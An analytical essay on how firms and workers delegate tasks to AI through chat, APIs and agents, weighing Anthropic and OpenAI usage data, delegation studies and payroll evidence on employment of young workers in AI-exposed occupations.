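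Ide and Talamàs take the AI's autonomy as given, set by technology or regulation. Xu and colleagues also derive the effects of each mode without explaining why a firm picks one, though they mention legal rules, liability and existing software as constraints. In the chain model, by contrast, the firm picks the cheapest arrangement. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) takes the same approach but includes the cost of risks such as unreliable output and reputational damage. In its basic model, the whole task goes to whichever person or machine is cheapest once those risks are included.

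If the office could choose freely among the uses in the table, it would automate, because that cuts the wage bill most. But if an assistant made familiar work 50% faster, augmentation would become slightly cheaper than automation. The office would then employ 67 fully qualified people and no separate experts, compared with 87 staff under automation. So a firm that chooses augmentation to save money can end up with fewer employees than if it had automated.

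A deployment channel can still have its own effect by changing the cost of automation. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that firms building their own systems duplicate development costs, which they can share if they use a common agent or AI service. A task that isn't worth automating for one small insurer could become worth automating if fifty insurers shared the cost.

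Whether a firm automates may depend on other firms' choices as well as its own costs. In *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), firms choose between human teams, which they pay whether or not business is good, and automation, which they buy as they use it. Workers spend their wages at other firms, so each firm's payroll supports the others' sales. If most firms keep their teams, demand can be strong enough to make keeping them worthwhile, but if most automate, weaker demand can make automation the better choice. Similar firms with the same AI could therefore end up mostly keeping their teams or mostly automating.

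This makes employment data harder to interpret, because firms that automate may be the ones whose work is easiest to check, and they might have cut jobs even if they had used AI only as an assistant. A rule or product restriction that forced similar firms to use different modes would give a clearer test.

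## How much work is delegated through each channel?

Economic models can show what happens after a firm delegates a task to AI, but measuring how often people delegate requires usage records, and AI companies hold most of them. Anthropic has published summaries of how people use Claude, called the Anthropic Economic Index, since February 2025, and OpenAI released a study of its agent, Codex, in June 2026. Anthropic found far more delegation through its API than through chat, and OpenAI found organizations moving much of their AI use from chat to agents. The size of the difference is harder to determine because the studies count different things.

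### How the Index labels a conversation

For the September 2025 edition, Appel and colleagues randomly sampled one million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, over about a week in August. They took another million records from customers who accounted for about half of the traffic on Anthropic's own API. Later editions also used a million of each.

Claude reads the sampled conversations and answers set questions about each one, and the researchers see only the totals. In the country figures, for example, a group appears only if it contains at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts.

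One label gives the O*NET task that a conversation matches. The most common match in November 2025 was modifying software to correct errors, which accounted for 6% of Claude.ai conversations and about 10% of API records. The label describes the task and not the person, so it can apply to both a student's homework and a professional's repair job. It also doesn't distinguish a one-line fix from a rewrite of an entire program.

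Another question asks how the user and the model divided the work. There are five possible patterns:

| Pattern | What happens | Example | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | The user hands over a task and the model completes it with little back-and-forth | "Translate this document" | Automation |
| Feedback loop | The model does the task and the user comments on the result as needed | "Edit this email", then "make it more casual" | Automation |
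| Task iteration | The user and the model work on the task together | A clerk and the model redraft a refusal letter paragraph by paragraph | Augmentation |
| Learning | The user asks for information or an explanation | A clerk asks what a policy means by "gradual damage" | Augmentation |
| Validation | The user asks for feedback on their own work | A clerk asks the model to check a payout he has calculated | Augmentation |

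The translation and email examples come from the June 2026 edition by Anthropic (2026), while the clerk's are invented. A feedback loop can be hard to distinguish from task iteration. A conversation in which someone asks for three changes to an email could plausibly be classified as either, and that classification determines whether it counts as automation.

Automation in this sense also differs from autonomy. The January 2026 edition, *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), gives the example of translating a paragraph into French. The user hands over the whole task, but the model has very little to decide.

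### Chat compared with the API

The table shows how the shares have changed. The small remainder on Claude.ai fitted none of the five patterns.

| Sample | Claude.ai, automation | Claude.ai, augmentation | API, automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 56% | not sampled |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | about 75% |
| February 2026 | 44% | 53% | sharply lower |

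The February figures for Claude.ai come from Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's March edition. In August 2025, 12% of API records showed augmentation.

The August 2025 sample was also the only one of these in which automation overtook augmentation on Claude.ai. Directive conversations had risen from 27% to 39% since the first sample, but fell back to 32% by November. Anthropic suggested that new features, such as memory and file creation, had encouraged people to collaborate more. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic had changed the model that labels the conversations. When Appel and colleagues relabeled their August conversations with an older version of Claude, the automation share was 45% instead of 49%. That difference is as large as the whole fall in the automation share between August and November. Small changes on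 Claude.ai are therefore hard to interpret, but a four-point error is far too small to explain the 28-point gap between chat and the API.

Appel and colleagues also compared automation with augmentation task by task. Automation was more common in 97% of tasks on the API and in 47% on Claude.ai. This measure exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because a task that users automate 51% of the time counts the same as one they automate 99% of the time. The researchers also entered zero wherever a pattern's share was hidden under the privacy rules. This probably happened to augmentation more often on the API, where it is rare.

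### What an API record leaves out

A Claude.ai record is a whole conversation, but an API record is a single prompt and a single reply. API requests aren't linked to earlier ones, so some records come from the middle of a longer exchange. A labeler that sees only one reply is less likely to notice that the user and the model were working something out together. This difference probably explains some of the gap between the channels.

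Anthropic also can't see what its customers do with the reply. Suppose an insurer's claims software asks Claude to summarize the file on a burst pipe, and a clerk reads the summary, corrects two mistakes and decides the claim. In Anthropic's data this would look like a whole task handed to the model and finished in one go, which is the directive pattern. If the clerk had pasted the same file into a chat window and discussed it with the model, the label would probably have been augmentation. This labeling error matters beyond Anthropic's reports because Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the Index's labels in their payroll study.

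Businesses that use the API hand over whole tasks more often than Claude.ai users do, but the tasks tend to be shorter and leave the model less freedom to make decisions. For the November sample, Claude estimated that a person working without AI would need 1.7 hours for the average API task and 3.1 hours for the average Claude.ai task. By Claude's own assessment, it succeeded at 49% of the API tasks and 67% of the Claude.ai tasks.

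Anthropic classed 74% of API records as work-related, and the share that matched office and administrative tasks rose by three points between August and November, to 13%. Customers used Claude for tasks such as sorting emails, drafting replies and scheduling meetings. On Claude.ai, only 46% of conversations were about work. The chat figures therefore include a lot of homework, travel planning and other non-work uses, and don't measure how people use chat in offices.

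In *Learning curves*, the March edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that automation on the API had "decreased sharply" in the February 2026 data, while augmentation had risen slightly. Since the shares add up to 100%, many more records must have fitted neither category. The most likely cause is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had come to make up a large share of the sampled API traffic. It splits a job into many small API calls, and the Index labels each call as a separate task. A call that only opens a file doesn't clearly fit either category. PPC Land, a marketing news site, also attributes the fall to the way workflows are classified.

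If that explanation is right, the Index recorded less automation just as people began to delegate longer jobs. The shares of two largely unattended uses, sales outreach and the monitoring of financial markets, had at least doubled since November in the same edition, which supports the explanation. The fall in recorded automation is poor evidence that businesses delegated less work to the model.

### How to get 78.7% augmentation from the same data

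Jadhav and Danve (2026) used Economic Index data in *The AI Skills Shift* and reached a very different total. They calculated that 78.7% of interactions are augmentation and concluded that AI is "overwhelmingly used to enhance human work rather than replace it".

The main reason is that they counted only directive use, 21.3% of the total, as automation. They counted feedback loops, another 32.5%, as augmentation because a person refines the output. Anthropic counts feedback loops as automation because the model does the task and the person only comments. Under Anthropic's rule, the same data give about 54% automation and 46% augmentation.

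Anthropic's figures for Claude.ai also imply a smaller share for feedback loops. Subtracting directive use from total automation leaves between 10% and 14%, less than half of what Jadhav and Danve found. They worked with patterns for 3,364 tasks instead of individual conversations. If they weighted each task equally, a task that hardly anyone brings to Claude counted as much as debugging. Anthropic's public data release, *EconomicIndex* (2025), includes a table of automation by task that could be used to calculate an equally weighted average, though it isn't certain that they used it.

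Whether feedback loops count as delegation matters a lot for judging whether AI mostly assists people, but much less for comparing channels. In November 2025, directive use alone was 32% on Claude.ai and 64% on the API. With feedback loops included, the figures were 45% and about 75%, so the gap is around 30 points either way.

### Agents, measured in tokens

The largest published comparison of agents with chat, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), uses a different unit, the tokens of text that Codex and ChatGPT each generate. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues all worked on the study as OpenAI employees or paid contractors. Codex began as a coding tool, but people also use it to draft documents and analyze data.

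The paper treats Codex as the agent and ChatGPT as the chatbot, and acknowledges that the division is rough. In one week in June 2026, 60.3% of exchanges in Codex and 21.9% of those in ChatGPT used at least one outside tool, such as a web browser.

| Users | Share of active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organizations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
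| OpenAI staff | nearly all | 99.8% |

In the four weeks to June 11, 2026, fewer than one in five active users in organizations used Codex, yet it produced nearly two-thirds of the text. This implies that the average Codex user generated about ten times as many tokens through Codex as the average active user did through ChatGPT.

A few heavy users can therefore make a whole workforce look as if it has switched to agents. Among engineers in organizations, Codex produced 88.3% of all tokens, but the average engineer got only 26.8% of their tokens from it, because many didn't use it at all. For legal staff, the figures were 17.6% and 1.9%. The share of all tokens shows how much text comes from agents, but the average share per person is a better guide to how many people have changed the way they work.

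OpenAI's own staff are not typical users. They have no usage limits, colleagues who build the product train them, and the company has pushed every department to adopt it. Johnston and colleagues present them as a preview of what happens when few obstacles to adoption remain. That may be right for software companies, but a claims office with old databases and strict rules about customers' data would still face obstacles even if its staff were eager to adopt the product.

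OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, a series on its business customers, gives a similar figure of 64% for June 2026. It also reports that the top tenth of firms generated 8.3 times as many tokens per active user as firms in the middle, up from 2.6 times in January. OpenAI ranks the firms afresh each month, so the firms in the top tenth may have changed. Between February and June, the number of weekly Codex users grew 108-fold in legal departments, which started with almost none, and fivefold in engineering.

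People also use the two products for different work. Writing is the most common use of ChatGPT in these companies, while coding and operating software systems make up nearly 75% of messages to agents. Comparing tokens therefore partly means comparing programming with writing, although Anthropic found that users delegate more in Claude Code than in chat even for the same types of output.

Each company's data also covers only its own products. A developer who occasionally asks ChatGPT a question but runs Claude Code all afternoon would appear in OpenAI's data as someone who only chats. The Codex comparison leaves out the software that businesses have built on OpenAI's API, so it can't be used to rank all three channels.

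More fundamentally, tokens don't measure hours of labor. An agent that tries three repairs and discards two generates more tokens than one that gets it right the first time. In chat, a one-sentence answer about what a policy covers might settle an expensive claim. OpenAI calls tokens an imperfect measure of business value but a useful proxy for how much work employees ask AI to take on. Even calling them a useful proxy seems generous. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the monthly token output of the median researcher at OpenAI grew more than fiftyfold, and it is implausible that each researcher delegated fifty times as much work. The token counts also don't show whether OpenAI needed more or fewer researchers.

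### Longer tasks and several agents at once

Johnston and colleagues came closer to measuring labor. They had a model read requests to Codex and estimate how long each would take an experienced person without AI. The requests came from a sample of 0.1% of individual users, all of whom had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data.

In December 2025, 35.4% of these users sent at least one request that would have taken a person an hour or more. By May 2026, 70.2% did. Over the same period, the share who sent at least one request that would have taken eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. These figures don't show how often users delegate long tasks, because someone who delegated a full day's work once counts the same as someone who does so every day. OpenAI describes the estimates as directional and not exact.

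Users tended to delegate the largest task at the start of a session. The first message was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for over an hour's work, and later messages mostly asked for narrower changes. Many of these sessions would probably meet the Index's definition of a feedback loop, which Anthropic classifies as automation but Jadhav and Danve classify as augmentation.

A person can also run several agents at once. At OpenAI, 28.6% of Codex users ran five or more at once at some point in a single week, and only 10.7% never ran more than one. Outside the company, about two-thirds of users never ran two agents at once, and most of the rest never ran more than two. The median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours on June 11, while the heaviest 1% used about 71 hours of agent time on an average day. These hours don't measure how much human work was replaced, because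 an hour of agent time could replace a day of someone's work or none.

### Who makes the decisions in an agent session?

Token counts and running time don't measure how much the person contributed. In *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic tried to measure this directly in Claude Code. It used a model to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 sessions by some 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026, and to attribute each decision to the user or to Claude. The decisions were divided into planning (what to do and when the job was finished) and execution (how to do it, such as which files to change and what code to write).

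On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. If an insurance manager used Claude Code to build a program that checks claim forms, she would typically decide which fields a complete form needs, and Claude would write nearly all of the code. In a typical session, the user wrote about four prompts and Claude took around ten actions per prompt. In about 2% of sessions, Claude averaged more than 100 actions per prompt.

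The user leaves most of the programming to the agent but keeps coming back to direct it, so "delegation" describes the stretches between prompts better than the session as a whole.

People who knew more about the task delegated more with each instruction. A prompt from someone the model rated as a novice led to about five actions, and one from an expert led to twelve. The difference remained after Anthropic controlled for the type of work, its estimated value and the user's occupation. In the March edition of the Index, however, chat users who had joined Claude at least six months earlier used directive requests less than newcomers did and worked with the model more iteratively. The two findings are compatible because knowing a subject well is different from having had an account for a long time, but they make it hard to argue that people simply delegate more as they gain experience with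 AI.

The estimate of who made each decision depends heavily on the labeling model's judgment. Anthropic could check some labels against automatic records. For example, more than 90% of the sessions that the model labeled as writing or changing code did contain code changes. But no automatic record shows who made a decision, and the sessions may be too long and complicated for human reviewers to judge this reliably.

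The study also left out sessions in which another program starts Claude Code or a user gives it a single command and it runs without further conversation. Anthropic describes this non-interactive use as a substantial share of activity. People presumably make the fewest decisions in these sessions, so their share of the planning across all Claude Code use is probably lower than 70%.

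## Does the channel itself cause more delegation?

People delegate more through APIs and agents than through chat, but the channel may not be the reason. Suppose one clerk in a claims office hands whole jobs to an agent, while another asks a chat assistant questions. The first clerk's tasks may be easier to hand over, or he might delegate with any tool. His agent may run on a better model, so he trusts it with more. Or the agent itself may lead him to delegate, because it can finish a job that a chat assistant can only describe.

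The channel itself causes more delegation only under the last explanation. If that effect is small, the first clerk would delegate almost as much as before if the employer replaced the agent with chat.

### Claude Code compared with chat

In the June 2026 Economic Index, Anthropic tried to separate some of these explanations. Claude rated how much each session left to the model's judgment, on a scale from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"), and classified what the session produced, such as an email, a translation or an app. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than a combined group of sessions in chat and Cowork, a more general Anthropic agent.

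About a third of the gap arose because people used Claude Code to make different things. Building an app leaves far more choices open than translating a letter. The other two thirds, about 0.25 points, came from people delegating more in Claude Code even when they made the same kind of thing. Claude Code scored higher for 26 of the 31 kinds of output compared. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of exchange, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt.

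Claude Code sessions also ran more often on Opus, the most capable model family in the comparison (54% of sessions, against 10% of the others). When Anthropic compared only sessions that ran on Sonnet, a less capable family, the gap shrank to 0.26 points. Anthropic concluded that the product probably matters more than the model. But it describes the adjustments for output and for model separately. If differences in output also explain a third of the Sonnet gap, about 0.17 points remain, a little under half of the original gap.

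Even that remainder is uncertain. Cowork is itself an agent, so a comparison with chat alone would probably show a larger gap. But the long list of file edits and commands in a Claude Code transcript could make the rater think the model was more independent than it was.

Other evidence also suggests that better models are not the whole explanation. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth, without the jumps we would expect if each new model had caused it. Johnston and colleagues similarly argue that model capability alone doesn't explain how people use Codex, because people with access to the same model use it differently.

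### People choose their channel

None of this proves that Claude Code causes delegation, because its users chose it. Someone who wants to hand over a blog post and do something else may open an agent, while someone who likes working through drafts may open a chat window. Their sessions would differ even if both products had the same effect on users. The choice matters even more for APIs. A company that has already decided to automate 10,000 forms can't paste them all into a chat window, so it decides to delegate before it chooses the channel.

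Comparing the same kind of output doesn't fully isolate the channel's effect. A weekly list of product updates and a personal essay can both be blog posts, but the first is much easier to delegate. A Claude Code user may also keep a style guide and notes in a folder that the agent reads before it starts, so the user can give as much direction with a single prompt as with several rounds of chat.

Developers may design their products around these differences between users. *Delegation and Oversight* (2026) models a provider that sets each product's price, the richness of its interface and a limit on how independently the agent can act. Users in the model differ in how ready they are to delegate, and the least ready may not delegate at all. In such a market, some of the difference in delegation between products would come from which users choose each product.

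There is some evidence of this sorting among Claude users who answered a survey linked to the June edition. The share of sessions in Claude Code was 6.3 percentage points lower for women than for men in similar occupations, and the share counted as automated was 7.3 points lower. Using Claude Code less may explain part of why women delegate less, but it could account for at most 6.3 of the 7.3 points, and only if every Claude Code session were automated and no other session were. Realistically it accounts for much less, so women and men probably also use the same products differently. Women made up only 12% of the sample, so the exact figures are uncertain.

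Anthropic reports that people in lower-income countries use Claude in more automated ways, even after adjusting for differences in tasks. This may be because workers there have less access to the skills and infrastructure that would let AI complement their work.

Experience seems to have different effects in different products. Long-standing chat users tend to give fewer directives, which contradicted Anthropic's earlier guess that sophisticated users would automate more. In Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving each step to intervening when something went wrong.

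Each product may teach its users different habits, which would be an effect of the channel. But the difference could also come from who uses each product, since early adopters differ from later ones and people who disliked a product no longer appear in its data. Anthropic describes an agent's autonomy as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product", which seems right but leaves open how much each contributes.

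Employers can also override their workers' preferences, so people's choice of channel is not a fixed trait. At OpenAI, legal and recruiting staff hardly used Codex in January 2026. According to Johnston and colleagues, Codex's share of output tokens in such departments rose to about 20% by early April and then to roughly 75% within a month, during the company's push for adoption.

A change to Claude Code's settings could provide a better test than comparing two products. The agent used to ask for approval before each action unless the user changed the setting. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default on most plans, and Enterprise customers were to get it later (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Researchers could compare Enterprise customers with other users before and after the change, since users who stayed on the default didn't choose to switch.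 They would need to measure more than approvals, because users had been approving 97% of these requests. Removing the requests might greatly increase recorded autonomy without changing who made the important decisions.

### Four cases that test the labels

A good comparison also needs labels that match what happened to the work. Like the tool that summarized the burst-pipe file, an API tool that suggests a payout for a clerk to approve or change would probably count as automation, because Anthropic can't see the clerk's review.

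To estimate how often people are involved, Anthropic had Claude examine almost a million actions that agents took through the API. Claude judged that 73% had a human involved in some way. Anthropic treats such estimates as upper limits, because Claude sometimes identified a human role where there was none. But Claude would also miss a clerk who approves payouts in an insurer's own software, so the true share could be higher or lower.

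Now suppose the pipeline rechecks 50,000 closed claims for overpayments and puts the results straight into a database, without anyone reading them. Its records could look the same as those from the clerk's tool, but this time "automation" describes the session accurately. Yet if the insurer never had enough staff to recheck old claims, no clerk has lost a task. The records may not even show whether the work was real. Anthropic couldn't determine whether the financial trades Claude ordered through the API took place, and it believes many of the riskiest actions were tests.

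Conversely, a chat can count as automation, even though people usually associate chat with assistance. If a manager ordered a complete report on flood claims with one prompt, for example, the conversation would get that label. The log wouldn't show whether she sent the report to her boss unchanged, spent a day rewriting it or never read it.

Stanford University researchers used Anthropic's data to study how people direct this kind of work. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* reports their finding that people set the direction in nearly three quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word. Claude inferred this from the conversations, though much of the editing presumably happens in other programs. Anthropic also warns that the results depend on how researchers word their questions to Claude, and that mistakes are hard to catch because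 nobody can read the underlying conversations.

When an engineer reviews an agent's code, the log is more complete, because Anthropic can link all the steps of a Claude Code session. It can see when users interrupt and often why. About a third of interruptions supply missing technical context or corrections, and in 7% the user wants to do the next step themselves, such as testing the code. But if an engineer reads the code in her editor and finds nothing wrong, or asks a colleague to check it, the log may not show that review. Anthropic also can't tell whether people end up using the code.

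Some of this code is work that nobody would have done before. OpenAI reports that more than a quarter of the work its staff in business functions did with Codex was engineering or coding. A finance employee who builds a small program to reconcile invoices may have taken a task from an engineer, or she may have built something no engineer would have had time for. The session would look the same in both cases, but only in the first has anyone's work moved to the agent.

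### Studies that come close to an experiment

*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (May 2026) noted that none of the earlier studies it reviewed had separated agentic from conversational use in observational data. A month later, Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues did so in *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (2026), using data from the AI company Perplexity, whose Search product answers questions and whose Computer product is an agent. They matched 10,000 pairs of sessions in which the same users had sent nearly identical opening requests to both products. Computer worked on its own for about 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for Search.

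This design deals with differences between tasks and users much better than Anthropic's comparison does. But people still decided when to use each product, and some may have turned to Computer because Search had given them a poor answer. Yang and colleagues also kept only Computer sessions in which the agent used tools for carrying out work, such as running code. Excluding sessions in which it merely answered a question probably widens the gap. Running time also doesn't measure how much human work the agent replaced. As PPC Land pointed out, three of the four authors work for Perplexity.

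The closest controlled study, *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), is smaller and older. In spring 2025, 20 students solved programming problems with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code and answers questions, and with OpenHands, an agent that can also edit files and run programs. Each student used both tools, in random order, on the same type of task.

The students typically copied the task description into both tools. With Copilot, they then had to set up the software and run the code themselves, while OpenHands did the setup and much of the debugging for them. The same people therefore delegated different amounts of work with the same instruction. This is the best available evidence that the interface itself affects delegation. It also suggests that the effect comes largely from what the tool can do once instructed, and only partly from how people phrase their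 requests.

The students solved 60% of the tasks with the agent and 25% with Copilot. Correct solutions took an average of 12.5 minutes of the user's time with the agent and 25.1 with Copilot. This time comparison is limited because it leaves out failed attempts and measures time differently for each tool. Chen and colleagues counted all the time from start to finish for Copilot, but only the time between runs for the agent. With the agent's own working time included, its total was 27.9 minutes. None of the students had used a coding agent before. The models also differed, because students could choose one for Copilot's chat, while the agent, OpenHands, always ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7.

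Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, found large differences in how much people used an AI assistant when they had the same interface. They assigned 73 students in rotation to three groups, all of which did the same 16 tasks in a web application, such as editing a post or deleting a user. One group had only ordinary menus and forms. The other two also had an AI assistant that could do the tasks, and the researchers told one of them to rely on it as much as possible. This instruction raised use of the assistant only modestly. About half of the variation in use was between people, and some students who were told to rely on the assistant never used it.

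Dizon and colleagues conclude that making an assistant the default wouldn't lead to uniform use either. That goes further than their evidence, because someone who follows an instruction still has to switch to the assistant, and a default can remove that effort. The tasks also took less than a minute on average, so the students had little to gain by delegating them. The study is good evidence that delegation depends partly on the user, but it can't show how much more people would delegate with an agent for long tasks.

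### The experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would have several hundred clerks handle the same kinds of claims with the same model through two interfaces, a chat assistant that can only reply and an agent that can carry a claim through to payment. Because people differ so much in how readily they delegate, each clerk should use both, in random order and for long enough to form habits.

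An agent differs from chat in at least two ways. It can reach the insurer's systems, and it can keep working without asking. A third version could have the same access as the agent but stop for approval before every step. If clerks delegated as much with this version as with the full agent, access would matter more than independence. To cover the API, a fourth version could process claims automatically and show the clerk only the results. The researchers would also have to record the clerks' work outside the AI product, including the time clerks spent checking and the errors they missed.

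Large employers can run trials like this. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes one in which Alibaba randomly assigned 647 customer service workers either to supervise an agent on suitable chats or to handle every chat themselves. However, the trial did not compare the agent with a chat assistant.

Even a perfect trial with individual clerks would measure delegation, not employment, because an insurer decides how many people to hire for a whole office. To find out whether the interface changes that number, researchers would have to assign each office a single interface and track its hiring, departures and workload for a year or more.

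## Has employment fallen where AI is used to automate?

Economists have studied this by comparing occupations, because nobody has yet given whole offices different AI interfaces and tracked their hiring. If AI reduces labor demand mainly when people delegate tasks to it, employment should have grown more slowly in occupations where automation is common than in those where people mostly use AI for help. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (revised August 2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues found this pattern among workers aged 22 to 25, but little sign of it among workers over 30.

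### The 19% shortfall

The payroll records come from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms with more than 26 million workers. The main sample follows a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, averaging the task ratings for each occupation that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least double the speed of the work, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. The ratings describe what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it that way.

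Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the most exposed group it grew by about 4%, so there is no sign of mass job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three.

The paper's headline figure of 19% combines those two changes. For every 1,000 young workers in exposed occupations in November 2022, there were about 890 in June 2026. If their numbers had grown as fast as those of young workers in less exposed occupations, there would have been 1,100. The difference of 210 is 19% of 1,100. Nearly half of it comes from growth in less exposed occupations, so the figure doesn't mean that 19% of exposed young workers lost their jobs.

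Few of these young workers seem to have lost their jobs. Young workers became less likely to leave their employers over this period, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. The difference was in hiring, where a gap opened between the two groups of occupations after 2022. Starting pay for young recruits was not clearly related to exposure.

### Automation and augmentation in one regression

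Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the automation and augmentation labels in the Anthropic Economic Index to test whether the type of use matters. Young people's employment fell in the occupations with the highest automation shares, but not in the same way in those with the highest augmentation shares, which had some of the fastest growth.

Occupations with a lot of automation may also have a lot of augmentation, or a lot of AI use overall. To separate these, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put all three into a single regression for each age group. Each occupation is one data point, and larger occupations count for more. The outcome is the percentage change in the occupation's employment between November 2022 and June 2026. The automation estimate therefore measures how much employment growth differed where automation was more common, among occupations with similar overall use and similar augmentation.

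The table shows the difference in employment growth, in percentage points, associated with an increase of one standard deviation in each kind of use. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between an occupation and the average. Asterisks mark estimates that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Age | Automation | Augmentation | Overall use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8* | +1.6 | −2.9 |
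| 26–30 | −3.6* | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| 31–34 | −1.7 | +1.4 | −1.7 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | +0.4 | −2.3 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | +2.4* | −2.0 |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | +1.5 | −3.7* |

A one-standard-deviation increase in automation is associated with about 10 percentage points less employment growth for the youngest workers, and this link weakens steadily with age. Augmentation is associated with small gains for workers over 40, although the estimate for those over 50 is only weakly significant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this age pattern their most direct evidence on how AI might be affecting jobs.

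The evidence that augmentation helps young workers is much weaker. The estimate of +1.6 is consistent with anything from a loss of about 2.5 points to a gain of nearly 6. With newer usage data, the estimate for the youngest workers becomes −1.0, also indistinguishable from zero, while the automation estimate is −8.4. This regression therefore doesn't show that a company would protect entry-level jobs by choosing assistive AI.

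The regression also can't show whether APIs or agents reduce employment more than chat. The estimates in the table use the Index's March 2025 release, which covered only Anthropic's consumer app. The newer data include API use, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues combined it with consumer use. The estimate from the combined data is slightly smaller, but this doesn't show that API use reduces employment less, because the data also come from a different period and the size of a standard deviation may have changed.

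So the table relates young people's employment to how often consumers delegate an occupation's tasks to AI in a chat product. Those consumers may not work in the occupation at all. The automation share is therefore a better measure of how easily people can delegate the tasks than of what employers have done. Work that is easy to specify for an AI is often also easy to specify for ordinary software or a contractor abroad, so employment could have fallen in occupations with a high automation share even if employers had made little use of AI.

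The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now updates the comparison monthly on its Canaries Dashboard. In the July 2026 update, young people's employment still fell or grew more slowly in occupations with a higher share of automation and had no clear relationship with augmentation. The lab describes these results as correlations, and its sample doesn't represent the whole American labor market.

### Other explanations for the gap

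Controlling for education narrows the overall exposure gap the most. In a sample of firms that goes back to 2018, young people's employment grew 17.9 points less in the most exposed group of occupations than in the least exposed. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap shrank to 9.1 points and was only weakly significant. In the sample that starts in 2021, it shrank from 19.3 points to 5.9 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

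The control for education compares occupations with similar shares of graduates, but no occupation in the least exposed group is more than 35% graduates. This makes it hard to separate the effect of AI from anything else that has happened to graduate jobs since 2022, such as the pandemic's disruption of young people's education. But language models are especially good at the written, standardized knowledge that universities teach. If AI reduces demand for graduates for that reason, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without this control as a range.

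The education test applies to exposure in general. The regression on automation and augmentation includes only the three usage measures, so it is unclear how much of the 10-point association would remain after adjusting for education.

Employment in exposed and unexposed occupations had also begun to diverge before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, probably because many people in them could work from home. Young people's employment in these occupations rose 13 points relative to the least exposed group by mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall, complete by November 2022, only reversed the pandemic gain. If nothing else had been happening, the decline should have stopped then, but it continued for more than three years.

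The continued decline rules out a simple return to normal, but it doesn't show that AI caused it. According to the dashboard's notes, a February 2026 update by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that with the broadest set of controls, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024. Earlier declines probably had other causes, since few companies could have reorganized their entry-level work around a chatbot within months of its release.

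A general slowdown in hiring could also hurt this group more than others. Workers are aged 22 to 25 for only four years, so the number in that age group in an occupation falls quickly unless employers keep recruiting. Exposed occupations are more likely to require a degree, so more of their new workers start at 22 or later. American firms have been hiring and losing fewer people since 2022, and this alone could have reduced the number of young workers in exposed jobs. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in occupations that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, which suggests that the slowdown is not the whole explanation.

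Studies differ on how much accounting for remote work changes the results. Lambert and Schindler found that it greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and junior hiring in data from online professional profiles and job advertisements. In the payroll data, the same adjustment only narrows the gap from 17.9 to 15.2 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences between the datasets.

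Some evidence suggests that AI is a cause. In the US states with the most Claude use relative to their labor force, employment of the most exposed young workers fell by about 19%, and the fall was smallest in the states with the least use. But states that adopt AI quickly may also have more technology companies, which hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Excluding technology firms narrows the national gap only slightly, so those cutbacks can't explain all of it.

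### Does the gap exist outside the payroll sample?

The payroll sample has a higher share of large firms and of workers in exposed occupations than the United States as a whole. It also follows only firms that stayed in business and kept using ADP. If a large insurer hires fewer graduates and a new company hires them instead, the sample includes only the insurer's drop in hiring.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their results against the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the survey, which was indistinguishable from zero.

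The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23.1 points in the payroll data and 21.3 in the survey. They differ on education, health care and public administration, where employment in the most exposed occupations grew 24.5 points faster than in the least exposed in the survey, but 7.4 points slower in the payroll data. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain part of this difference.

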